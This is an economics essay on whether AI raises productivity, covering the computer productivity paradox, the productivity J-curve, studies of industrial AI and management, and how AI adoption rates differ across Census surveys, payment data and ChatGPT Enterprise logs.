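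TFP growth rose from 0.34% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 0.99% between 1995 and 1998, but Jorgenson and Stiroh traced much of the gain to the industries that made computers and semiconductors. Finance and other services, among the heaviest users of IT, continued to lag, although economists measure their output badly. The Bank of England's estimate for AI shows a similar split between suppliers and users.

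The economist Robert Gordon was the best-known sceptic. In 2000 he argued that about half a percentage point of the productivity growth of the late 1990s was due to the business cycle and would not last. He withdrew most of this claim in *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation* (2004), because productivity growth had risen further after the boom ended, from an average of 2.45% a year from 1995 to 2000 to 3.51% a year from mid-2000 to the end of 2003.

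This raised a new problem for those who credited IT, because spending on computer hardware had fallen from an average of 0.96% of GDP in 1997–2000 to 0.71% in 2002. Gordon suggested that companies had cut costs sharply after their profits fell, and that they were also benefiting from the training and reorganisation they had paid for during the boom. Only the second explanation is a delayed gain from IT, and the figures do not show how much of the growth came from each.

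Gordon also used Oliner and Sichel's figures to recalculate how much of the revival was due to making and using IT. He got 81% with the data available in 2000, 98% for the same years after statisticians revised the data, and 76% when he extended the period to 2002. Economists took much longer to agree on how much of the speedup in productivity to credit to computers than to agree that it had happened.

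### Little lasting gain in computer-using factories

A decade later, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) reopened the question in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*. They compared 387 US manufacturing industries between 1980 and 2009 by the share of their investment that went into computers. At first sight, computers appeared to help a great deal. Productivity grew by about 10% more per decade in an industry that was one standard deviation more computer-intensive than another.

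Nearly all of this came from industries that made computers. When Acemoglu and colleagues excluded them, computer-intensive industries were ahead by at most a few percentage points in the late 1990s, and that advantage had disappeared by 2009. A different measure, based on factories' use of 17 advanced technologies such as computer-controlled machines, gave better results for the 1980s and 1990s but again showed little further gain after 1999.

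Where output per worker did rise faster in these industries, it was because they shed workers faster than they lost output. That is strange if computers were making them more efficient, since lower costs should have helped them sell more. They may have lost sales for other reasons, such as foreign competition, but Acemoglu and colleagues could not find a simple explanation that fitted all their results.

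The study covers only manufacturing, and it compares industries with each other. If computers had raised productivity equally in every industry, it would have found no effect. Its findings do not necessarily conflict with the evidence from individual firms. Suppose that one of two furniture makers installs a computerised ordering system and takes a tenth of the other's customers. Total furniture sales stay the same, so the computer user's gain appears in data on firms but not in data on industries. Such redistribution may account for some of the returns that Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured.

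The computer industry itself became far more productive, and large firms that invested in computers generally did well, especially if they reorganised their work. But economists still dispute how much computers raised productivity in the industries that used them, so it is not clear that the paradox went away in the late 1990s.

### Arguing from computers to AI

People often cite computers as a reason for patience with AI, and the precedent supports part of that argument. Economists could find no gain from computers in the national productivity figures of the 1980s, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that computers were useless.

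The lack of a visible effect on national productivity after ten years is very weak evidence that a technology is useless. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be useful or useless, and that 90% of useful technologies have no visible effect in their first ten years, while useless ones never have a visible effect. Seeing no effect then lowers the probability that the technology is useful from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. The 90% is invented, but Brynjolfsson's calculation suggests that the true figure is high for any technology that starts as a small part of the economy.

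In the same calculation, the slow start lowered the probability slightly and could not have raised it. The computer precedent therefore doesn't make disappointing results a good sign, though people sometimes talk as if it did.

They are reasoning from a biased sample. Computers and electricity are famous examples of slow payoffs because they did eventually pay off, and few people write histories of technologies that never did. One or two successes can show that a late payoff is possible, but not how likely it is. To estimate that, we would need to list technologies while they were all still disappointing and then count how many recovered. Ping Wang's eight fashionable technologies are a small step in that direction, since the list includes some that faded as well as some that lasted.

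A precedent is useful only if the two cases are similar, and in 1998 Triplett objected on these grounds to the claim that computers would follow the same path as electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, far faster than the price of electricity fell in its early decades. Computers therefore replaced older calculating machines almost at once, while many factories kept their water wheels and steam engines for years because electricity was not cheap enough. Triplett thought that the most valuable uses of computers had probably come first, so the gains still to come would be smaller. But productivity growth was already speeding up when Triplett wrote, so a forecaster who relied on the analogy would have been roughly right about the outcome, though perhaps for the wrong reasons.

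Many workers can use AI on equipment their employers already have, which might make the wait for productivity gains shorter than it was with computers. But AI tools also change so quickly that a firm may have to redesign its work more than once, which might make the wait longer. We cannot tell from the history of computers which effect is stronger.

The computer productivity paradox does offer an example of a better argument for patience than the claim that gains will come eventually. Brynjolfsson argued that the gains from computers were invisible because the stock of computers was too small, which implied that they would become visible as the stock grew. If US productivity growth had stayed at its old rate through 2000 while companies went on buying computers at the same pace, that would have been evidence against his argument. Someone who says that AI's gains are on their way should be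 able to say roughly when they ought to appear, and in which firms or industries.

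## Why productivity can fall before it rises

The productivity J-curve is the best-developed argument that the gains from AI are delayed rather than absent. In this theory, a firm has to pay for many other changes before it benefits from a technology like AI, so its productivity falls before it rises. The idea draws heavily on the history of electricity in factories.

### Factories built around the motor

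In 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes this figure from Paul David's 1990 article comparing computers with electrification. Factories usually had one large steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts.

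That gained them almost nothing, Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarising David's argument. The gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. This took a long time. More than half of American manufacturing establishments still had no electricity in 1919, according to Syverson's slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022). David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), find that productivity growth in US manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War, as new factories built around electric power spread.

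The new buildings and layouts were complements to the electric motor. Two changes are complements if together they raise productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. Castell, the insurer whose AI summaries wait for a senior adjuster's signature, has not made a complementary change, such as letting ordinary staff approve small claims. Suppose the AI alone would not raise productivity, and the new rule alone would raise it by only 1%, because staff read the files slowly without summaries. Suppose also that the two together would raise it by 5%. If Castell tested each change separately, it would probably reject both.

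Many complements are intangible capital: lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes and trained staff. Castell would record £300,000 spent on an office as an investment, but it would record the same amount spent on wages for people who rewrite its rules and retrain their colleagues as a running cost, although the benefits may last just as long. McGrattan (2017), in *Intangible Capital and Measured Productivity*, argues that firms invest in intangible assets at close to the rate they invest in tangible ones, and that GDP leaves out part of the intangible investment.

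### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose that Castell's claims department has 100 employees, who each settle 1,000 claims a year. For two years, the company has three of them redesign its processes around AI instead of settling claims. They then return to their old jobs, and the new processes let every employee settle 1,050 claims a year.

| Year | Staff settling claims | Claims settled | Recorded productivity, compared with year 0 | Output including the redesign |
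|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | – | 100,000 |
| 1 | 97 | 97,000 | −3% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 97 | 97,000 | −3% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 105,000 | +5% | 105,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 105,000 | +5% | 105,000 |

The last column counts the redesign as output, equal to the 3,000 claims a year that the three employees could have settled instead. By that measure the department's productivity never fell, because the three were producing the redesign. The department's accounts omit this output in years 1 and 2, so they understate its productivity.

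From year 3 the error reverses, and the accounts overstate the gain in efficiency. They show the same employees and equipment as in year 0, so the whole 5% increase appears to come from greater efficiency. But the department now has another input, a redesigned process for which it gave up the equivalent of 6,000 claims. If such an asset has to earn 25% a year to cover its wear and a normal profit, 1,500 of the 5,000 additional claims are the return on that investment, and the true gain in efficiency is 3.5%.

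Castell doesn't recover the 6,000 claims until early in year 4. If its managers answered a survey at the end of year 3 about how AI had affected productivity over the past three years, they could honestly say it had made no difference, since the department had settled 299,000 claims instead of 300,000.

### The equation for a whole economy

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, applied this reasoning to national accounts. Syverson's slides give a simple version of their result:

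true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)

Here η is unrecorded intangible investment as a share of total output, where the total includes that investment. The equation includes the growth of intangible investment because the accounts omit this investment from output. It also includes the growth of capital because the accounts omit the stock of intangibles from inputs, and the simple version assumes that this stock grows as fast as recorded capital.

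When a new technology starts to spread, firms increase their intangible investment quickly. Suppose that η is 2%, intangible investment grows by 30% a year, capital grows by 3% and measured TFP growth is 0.5%. True TFP growth is then 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × (30% − 3%) = 1.03%, about twice the measured rate. When intangible investment later levels off, the difference in brackets becomes −3% and the measured rate is slightly too high. Measured productivity therefore falls behind true productivity and then catches up, roughly in the shape of a J.

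The size of the error depends on how fast intangible investment is growing as well as how large it is. Syverson estimates that each dollar of research and development comes with about another dollar of unrecorded intangibles. These intangibles hardly distort measured TFP growth, because firms have invested in research at a stable rate for decades.

Nobody can observe intangible capital directly, so researchers infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm at ten dollars more when it has one more dollar of computers, researchers assume that the other nine dollars are intangible capital. An earlier study estimated the increase in value at about $12 per dollar of computers, with a standard error of $4, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. Syverson mostly used $10 in the slides. In the published article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that US TFP at the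 end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed, after allowing for the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software.

Share prices are an uncertain guide to how much unrecorded capital a firm has. A firm may be worth more than its recorded assets because it can charge high prices, or because investors are excited. Li found that shares rose for a while when companies merely talked more about AI, so during an AI fashion the method could count enthusiasm as capital. Crouzet and Eberly (2021), in *Intangibles, markups, and the measurement of productivity growth*, estimate that missing intangibles combined with rising markups (the gap between prices and costs) could account for between one-third and two-thirds of the decline in measured US TFP growth. Syverson concludes in his slides that the J-curve does not explain the slowdown after 2004, because correcting for it makes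 the slowdown larger. The two analyses correct for different things, but their conclusions differ so much that a forecaster should not rely heavily on either.

### Industrial AI in American factories

In the J-curve of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the fall in productivity is mainly an effect of how productivity is measured. American manufacturers that adopted AI seem to have had real losses as well. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) used a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories and data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The AI, all of which predates ChatGPT, included machine vision, speech recognition, automated guided vehicles, AI-enabled robots, and systems that forecast sales or schedule maintenance. About 23% of factories used any AI in 2021, and only 8% of production relied on it.

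McElheran and colleagues found no relationship between a factory's AI use and how much it produced once they controlled for size and industry. Factories that used more AI did produce more, but they also tended to be larger. When the researchers also controlled for management, other digital technology, machinery and many other factors, total factor productivity was 1.3% lower in a factory whose AI use was one standard deviation higher.

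Struggling factories might have turned to AI for help, in which case the loss would partly predate the AI. In one of the study's estimates, factories that were less productive in 2019 used somewhat more AI in 2021. But *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a later article by the same team (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that earlier productivity does not predict use.

To isolate the effect of AI better, McElheran and colleagues used data on whether a factory's manager cited a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. This influences whether the factory uses AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. They estimated a TFP loss of about 44%, with a plausible range of about 13% to 65%. The estimate applies only to factories that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

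Another reason to distrust the 44% is that it depends on a small difference in AI use. Factories whose managers did not cite a lack of expertise had about 6% lower labour productivity, but their AI use was only 0.08 standard deviations higher. The method attributes the whole productivity difference to that small difference in AI use, so it multiplies the productivity difference by about twelve. If the managers' answers reflect anything else about their factories, the resulting error is multiplied too. McElheran and colleagues did find some support for the method. Expertise made no difference to AI use in workshops that make small custom orders or in firms with a single factory, and it made no clear difference to productivity in those groups either. Even with this support, the size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction.

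They also compared the same firms in 2012, when hardly any used AI, and in 2017. A firm with one standard deviation more AI use became about 2% less productive, close to the first estimate.

The J-curve also requires an upturn, and there was a small one. Between 2017 and 2021, labour productivity grew by about 0.3% more in firms with one standard deviation more AI, and employment by 0.8% more. The productivity gain offsets less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss, although the two figures come from slightly different measures. The estimate of the gain also covers only firms that survived until 2021. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify when AI starts to benefit firms, and that the later effects may be less favourable than they estimated.

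Older firms gained least from the upturn. The estimates imply that labour productivity grew by about 2% more in the very youngest firms that used more AI, but only by about 0.3% more in a firm aged 25. Older factories also had the largest early losses. By the same method that gave the 44% figure, factories at least 25 years old lost 68% of their TFP, while younger ones had no clear loss.

Part of the reason may be that older factories have established management systems that AI can displace. McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards for engineers to fix. Systems like that take years to build. Older factories that adopted AI gave up some structured management practices, especially having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this alone would reduce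 a factory's TFP by about 32%, and conclude that it explains roughly half of the 68% loss.

"Roughly half" is probably too high, because percentage losses compound. A factory that loses 32% of its TFP by abandoning practices and then 53% of what remains has lost 68% in total, so the abandoned practices account for closer to a third of the loss. The 32% figure also relies on an experiment in Indian factories to estimate the value of good management, although an estimate from American factories gives a similar result.

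MacroMed, the medical manufacturer described earlier, gained from its new machines only after it abandoned its old working methods. The older factories in this study, however, seem to have lost output by dropping methods that worked. Redesigning a firm's processes can therefore destroy intangible capital as well as create it, and managers may not know at the time which they are doing.

### British managers and AI

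If AI benefits firms only when they are well managed, well-managed firms should be more willing to adopt it. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, tested this on 1,292 British firms that either used AI in 2023 or regarded it as relevant to their business but had not tried it. About a third were users. A 2020 survey had given each firm a management score between 0 and 1. A firm that scored one standard deviation (0.16) higher than another was about four percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023.

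Tracking performance figures and setting targets were the best predictors of AI use. Older American factories gave up similar practices after adopting AI, so some firms may have been abandoning what had made them ready for it.

The management score did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Coyle and colleagues suggest that AI is particularly demanding for organisations because people have to check its output, adjust it and fit it into their decisions. They also caution that AI was new in 2023 while the other technologies were established, so good management may matter mostly for adopting unfamiliar technology.

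Fashion could produce the same result. Managers who set formal targets may also read more of the business press and hire more consultants, and in 2023 both were promoting AI much more than robots. Coyle and colleagues also compared firms that used AI with firms that had tested it but were not using it. If good management helps firms make AI work, the users should have had higher scores, but there was no clear difference. The comparison is imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible.

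Firms that used AI in 2023 had spent about four times as much as non-users on software and databases in 2021, and about six times as much on advertising and marketing. This is the kind of spending on complements we would expect from the J-curve, although the figures aren't adjusted for firm size. The study measures AI adoption but not its benefits, so it can't show whether the spending paid off.

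### Can the J-curve excuse any failure?

Critics can object that managers can use the J-curve to excuse any failed investment. In years 1 and 2, Castell's figures would be the same whether or not its redesign was going to work. If it fails, its managers can call the 3% loss the dip, and in year 4 they can say the dip is lasting longer than expected. Adjusting the accounts makes this worse, because a redesign that achieved nothing would still count as 6,000 claims' worth of capital if statisticians valued it at what it cost.

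This is a fair criticism of how people often use the J-curve, but the theory does predict some things that we wouldn't expect from adoption driven by fashion, including measurable spending on complements. Castell could name the three employees it moved and the rules they rewrote. Velmar, the food manufacturer with 2,000 mostly idle licences, moved nobody and changed nothing, so it can't claim to be in the dip without the investment that causes one. McElheran and colleagues found complementary changes in American factories, which installed more robots and held more unfinished goods when they used more AI.

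The J-curve also predicts an upturn, but this can be tested only if someone sets a date for it in advance, because managers who set the date afterward can always move it. If Castell's managers say before they start that each employee will settle 1,050 claims by year 3, and the figure is still 1,000 at the end of year 4, they should accept that the redesign failed. The American factories pass this test only in part. Their productivity did start to recover, but nobody had predicted when it would or by how much.

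The theory also implies larger gains where the complements are present. Suppose two Castell offices use the same AI, but only one lets ordinary staff approve small claims. That office should gain more. If both gain equally, the complement was unnecessary. If neither gains, either the AI is of little use or some other complement is missing. Blaming a missing complement is another way to rescue the theory from a bad result, so managers should list the complements in advance too. As with computers and decentralised work in the 1990s, the comparison is more convincing if something other than good management determined which firms made the changes.

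### Does generative AI need a dip?

Generative AI seems as if it should cause a much smaller initial drop in productivity than electric motors or machine vision. A firm can rent it by the month and cancel if it disappoints. Staff can learn to use a chatbot in days, and the firm doesn't have to remodel its buildings.

But the dip comes mainly from redesigning the work. If Castell's staff use a chatbot only to draft letters, the company moves nobody to other duties and its productivity doesn't dip, but it probably gains little. If it wants AI to settle claims from start to finish, it has to decide who checks the results, who is responsible for mistakes and what the adjusters do instead. It has to make these decisions whether it bought the AI or rents it. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play", though this was about industrial AI.

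Firms can also lose know-how when they adopt generative AI, as the older factories did with industrial AI. McElheran and colleagues mention Klarna, a Swedish payments company that, according to news reports, replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to rehire because the quality was poor. Coyle and colleagues leave open whether easier tools will lower organisational barriers to AI or more sophisticated uses will raise them. They note that large British firms remained more likely than small ones to use AI even as language models became cheaper and easier to use.

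The surveys of 2026 show no clear dip among companies. Executives' answers in the four-country survey imply a small average gain, although executives may be slow to notice a loss or reluctant to report one. Yu and colleagues' study reports a dip in profit margins, but the evidence for it is weak. The simplest explanation is that most firms use AI lightly and have not redesigned much of their work. If so, the J-curve is a poor explanation for their small gains, because it describes a delayed return on an investment that these firms haven't made. It may still be a good forecast of what will happen if they start to redesign their work seriously.

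Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn has already begun. His op-ed "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible" (reported in Fortune, February 2026) put US productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an earlier average of 1.4%. The evidence included a revision that cut the number of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy continued to grow. The revision removed about 400,000 of roughly 160 million jobs, so by itself it raised output per worker by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

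Torsten Slok, looking at much the same economy, found no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. He wrote that there might be a J-curve for AI, then added, "Maybe not." The San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure of productivity also barely grew over the year. Even if productivity growth did nearly double, the national figure does not show whether the firms behind the increase had redesigned their work around AI. The J-curve could explain the upturn only if productivity rose most in the firms that had redesigned their work.

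## How surveys, spending records and usage logs count adoption

To find out whether productivity rose most in the firms that redesigned their work, economists would need to know which firms use AI and how deeply. Published estimates differ even on how many firms use it at all. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 57% of the payment company Ramp's business customers paid for AI in October. McKinsey's latest survey puts the figure at 89% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Surveys of workers give 35% to 40%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

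These figures can all be accurate, because they measure different things:

| Measure | Who supplies the data | What counts as use | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US employers, except farms | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms, all counting equally | 25% |
| Worker surveys | Individual US workers | Using AI on the job | Workers | 35–40% |
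| Executive survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | Senior executives | The firm uses some form of AI | US firms, with larger ones counting for more | 78% |
| McKinsey survey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Respondents, weighted by their country's share of world GDP | 89% |
| Ramp's index (Kharazian) | Payment records of US firms | A payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's business customers | 57% |

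### The Census Bureau's question

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best guide to the typical American firm, because its sample represents all businesses with employees outside farming. Willison explains that the Bureau splits 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks. The question about AI use covers only the previous two weeks, so a landscape gardener who last used AI in August, to write a price list with a chatbot, would truthfully answer "no" in October.

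Until the autumn of 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". This wording excluded simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). EIG, an American think tank, reports that the adoption rate by this definition rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3%.

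Almost all of that seven-point jump came from the wording. Yu and colleagues report that the old measure rose by 4.0 percentage points in the year to October 2025, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, growth in adoption would explain less than half a point of the jump.

The new wording also counted companies that barely use AI. Velmar, the food manufacturer with 2,000 mostly idle licences, would have answered "no" to the old question because it doesn't use AI to make its food. It would answer "yes" to the new one because, with that many licences, someone has almost certainly opened the tool in the last two weeks.

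The new question may still miss a lot of use. In the European Union's equivalent survey, firms say whether they use each of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. In the St. Louis Fed article, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and colleagues used this pattern to predict that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Bureau changed its question later that year, it found only half that share. One likely reason is that a list reminds people of uses they would otherwise overlook. A shop owner may not think of the software that transcribes customer calls as AI until they see speech recognition on the form. The Bureau also found higher rates when it asked some firms more detailed questions.

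The rate kept rising under the new wording and reached 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next two readings, in the table Kent Applied compiled, were 24.2% and 25.0%.

The small dip probably does not mean that the new name confused people. Consecutive rounds survey different groups of firms, so the fairest comparison is with the round twelve weeks earlier, when mostly the same firms should have answered. In the two rounds after the change, the rate was 2.4 and 2.6 points higher than twelve weeks earlier, within the range of 2.1 to 3.2 points for the last four rounds before it. Single readings are also noisy. The rate fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February 2026 but had recovered by early March.

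Firms seem to answer the survey thoughtfully, since their plans have matched what they did next fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June the rate was in line with that, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Firms' answers to the survey's AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, implied a rate of 22% within six months, and the rate in July was just under 22%.

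### Counting firms and counting workers

Most American firms are small, so a rate that counts every firm equally mainly describes small firms. In the autumn of 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) used the same AI supplement to calculate the rate by share of firms and by share of workers. They found that 18% of firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

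The 32% is the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. In worker surveys, 35% to 40% of people say they use AI on the job. If both figures are right, at least 3% to 8% of workers use AI at firms that told the Bureau they did not. The true share is probably much higher, because many people at AI-using firms may never use it. The comparison is inexact because worker surveys can include, for example, public employees and people who last used AI a month ago.

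Bick and colleagues think the difference between firms' and workers' adoption rates was "mostly illusory", a result of the Bureau's narrow question. That was a reasonable conclusion about the old figures, which put firm adoption at 5% to 7%. But the evidence for it relies partly on the predicted 34%, and the figure from the new question was 17%. Some of the remaining difference may be workers who use a free chatbot without telling the manager who fills in the form.

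Worker surveys pick up this hidden use, so they are a better measure of how many people have found AI worth trying. They don't reliably show what companies have decided, and workers may exaggerate their use if their managers expect them to use AI.

### Asking executives and McKinsey's contacts

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at about the same time as the Census Bureau ran its supplement, and found a US AI adoption rate of 78%, compared with the Bureau's 18%. Weighting the Bureau's figure by employment raises it to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between them, although the St. Louis Fed article attributes much of the difference to weighting. The rest must come from how the surveys ask about AI and who agrees to answer. An executive who is interested in AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about it.

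McKinsey's panel is even less representative of the average firm. Benaich notes that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which very few firms have. Respondents come from all levels, but of the roughly 1,500 who described their own use of AI at work, 72% were executives or senior managers. McKinsey's rate is also a share of respondents, not companies, so a company with five respondents can count five times.

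McKinsey has also loosened its definition of adoption. In 2017 an organisation counted only if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale. Since 2025 it has counted if it regularly uses AI in at least one function. A company whose marketing team writes advertisements with a chatbot would count today but probably would not have counted in 2017, so part of the long-term rise in reported adoption comes from the change in definition.

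Once nearly everyone in a survey has adopted a technology, only questions about depth of use can show whether anything is changing. McKinsey's adoption rate rose from 88% in 2025 to 89% in 2026, while the share of respondents whose organisations used AI in at least three functions rose from 51% to 56%. Among organisations that used AI, the share that said they were scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%.

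### Following the money

Payment records do not depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm. Ramp's software reads the card payments, bills and receipts of tens of thousands of American businesses, and counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. By this measure, Velmar is an adopter every month, no matter how rarely its staff open the tool.

The index also misses the use of free tools and of AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. In its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than most businesses, but argues that adoption is likely higher than its estimate because the estimate leaves out free tools.

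This is probably true of Ramp's own customers, but not of American businesses in general. In March 2026, Ramp's adoption rate was 50.4%, compared with the Census Bureau's 18.9%. Ramp's many technology customers cannot explain the whole difference. Even hotels and restaurants, the sector with the lowest rate in Ramp's data, were at 28%, so no reweighting of sectors could bring Ramp's total down to the Bureau's figure. Either Ramp's customers are unusual within their own industries or the Bureau is missing many users.

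Payment records are more informative about how much firms spend. In October 2026, the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while firms in the top 1% typically spent about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. A firm at the median and a firm in the top 1% each add the same amount to the adoption rate, although one spends about 600 times as much per employee. Ramp has itself shifted its attention from the number of adopters to spending per employee, as it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

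Spending is still an imperfect measure of use, because prices change fast. AI suppliers often charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. In October the average price per token fell by 21%, while spending on tokens rose by about 2% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If total spending on tokens rose by 1%, firms bought 1.01 / 0.79 ≈ 1.28 times as many tokens as in September, an increase in use that spending figures alone would not show.

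### One economy, nine adoption rates

Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms with 30,000 workers: 900 firms with 10 workers each, 90 with 100 and 10 with 1,200. A statistical office asks each firm whether it uses AI in any function, and 180 say yes: 150 small firms, 25 medium-sized ones and five large ones. Of these, 100 use AI to produce their goods or services, and at 30, most staff use it every week.

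The 180 firms employ 10,000 people, of whom 4,500 use AI. Another 6,000 people, at 520 of the other 820 firms, use free chatbots without their managers' knowledge.

Of the 180 firms, 150 pay for AI and 30 use free tools. Another 50 firms pay for licences that nobody has used for weeks. A card company has 100 customers, mostly young technology firms, and 55 of them pay for AI. A consultancy hears from 100 managers, many of them at the same few large companies, and 89 of the managers work at firms that use AI.

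| What someone might call the adoption rate | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms where most staff use AI every week | 30 of 1,000 firms | 3% |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 100 of 1,000 firms | 10% |
| Firms that say they use AI in any function | 180 of 1,000 firms | 18% |
| Firms that pay for AI | 200 of 1,000 firms | 20% |
| Workers employed by firms that say they use AI | 10,000 of 30,000 workers | 33% |
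| Workers who use AI | 10,500 of 30,000 workers | 35% |
| The card company's customers that pay for AI | 55 of 100 customers | 55% |
| Firms where at least one person uses AI | 700 of 1,000 firms | 70% |
| The consultancy's respondents whose firms use AI | 89 of 100 respondents | 89% |

Nobody in this economy lied or made a mistake in counting. Without a definition, "AI adoption" could mean anything from 3% to 89%.

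The rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with the work. If managers at the 520 firms discovered the free chatbots and approved them, the statistical office's figure would rise from 18% to 70%, although everyone was doing the same tasks in the same way. If all 10,000 workers at the 180 firms started using AI for half the day, that would matter far more for productivity, but the figure would stay at 18%.

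### What ChatGPT's logs show

AI suppliers can measure depth of use directly because their systems record every message. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. It counts the messages workers sent, the people who were active and the tokens ChatGPT produced in reply (output tokens).

Output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025. If the total was 100 in June 2025, it was about 700 in March 2026, with about 400 from existing customers and 300 from new ones. Existing customers therefore produced about half of the growth, which a count of adopters would not have shown.

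A fourfold rise in tokens does not necessarily mean four times as much work, since

output tokens = active users × messages per user × tokens per reply

Tokens would quadruple if the number of users, messages per user and tokens per message each rose by 59%. They would also quadruple if the same people asked the same number of questions and a new model wrote replies four times as long. The study's data on messages and users are therefore a useful check on its token counts.

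AI use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If the growth came only from firms gradually learning to use AI, we would expect its timing to depend on when each firm adopted. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly. That could have been a better model, but it could also have been many executives telling their staff to use AI more at around the same time.

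The logs also show that early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. An executive's own habits are therefore a poor guide to how much the firm uses AI. Among listed US companies, larger ones were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee, so a survey that gives more weight to large firms may report a high adoption rate even when use per employee is low.

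The study covers only one product from one supplier, and leaves out personal accounts and other OpenAI plans. Customers also move between suppliers. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 30.6% between January and March 2026, while OpenAI's share slipped slightly. OpenAI's logs could therefore miss a large part of the growth in AI use, or count some use that moved from elsewhere. Three of the study's five authors work at OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its customers use the product heavily, although this is no reason to think the counts are wrong.

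Most importantly, the logs do not measure what the firms produced. Chatterji and colleagues linked some accounts to company finances and found that listed companies with more revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. But they measured revenue before adoption, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the difference. If the insurer Castell doubled the number of its AI summaries, its logs would show much deeper use, but it would pay customers no sooner because claims would still wait for a senior adjuster's signature.

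### When managers reward use

Usage counts are most informative when nobody has a reason to inflate them. In 2026, several large technology companies gave their employees a reason.

In April, Fortune (2026) described a league table that a Meta employee had built on the company's internal network. The table, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models, tracked the tokens used by more than 85,000 employees, ranked the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Meta had also told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. The table came down two days after the news broke. Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily, but the company reportedly kept an official dashboard for its software engineers.

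Employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder, or about 700 million each. At four characters a token, each employee's share is roughly the text of 5,000 books. AI agents that write software reread the same files many times as they work, so a large count does not prove waste. But The Decoder also reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts.

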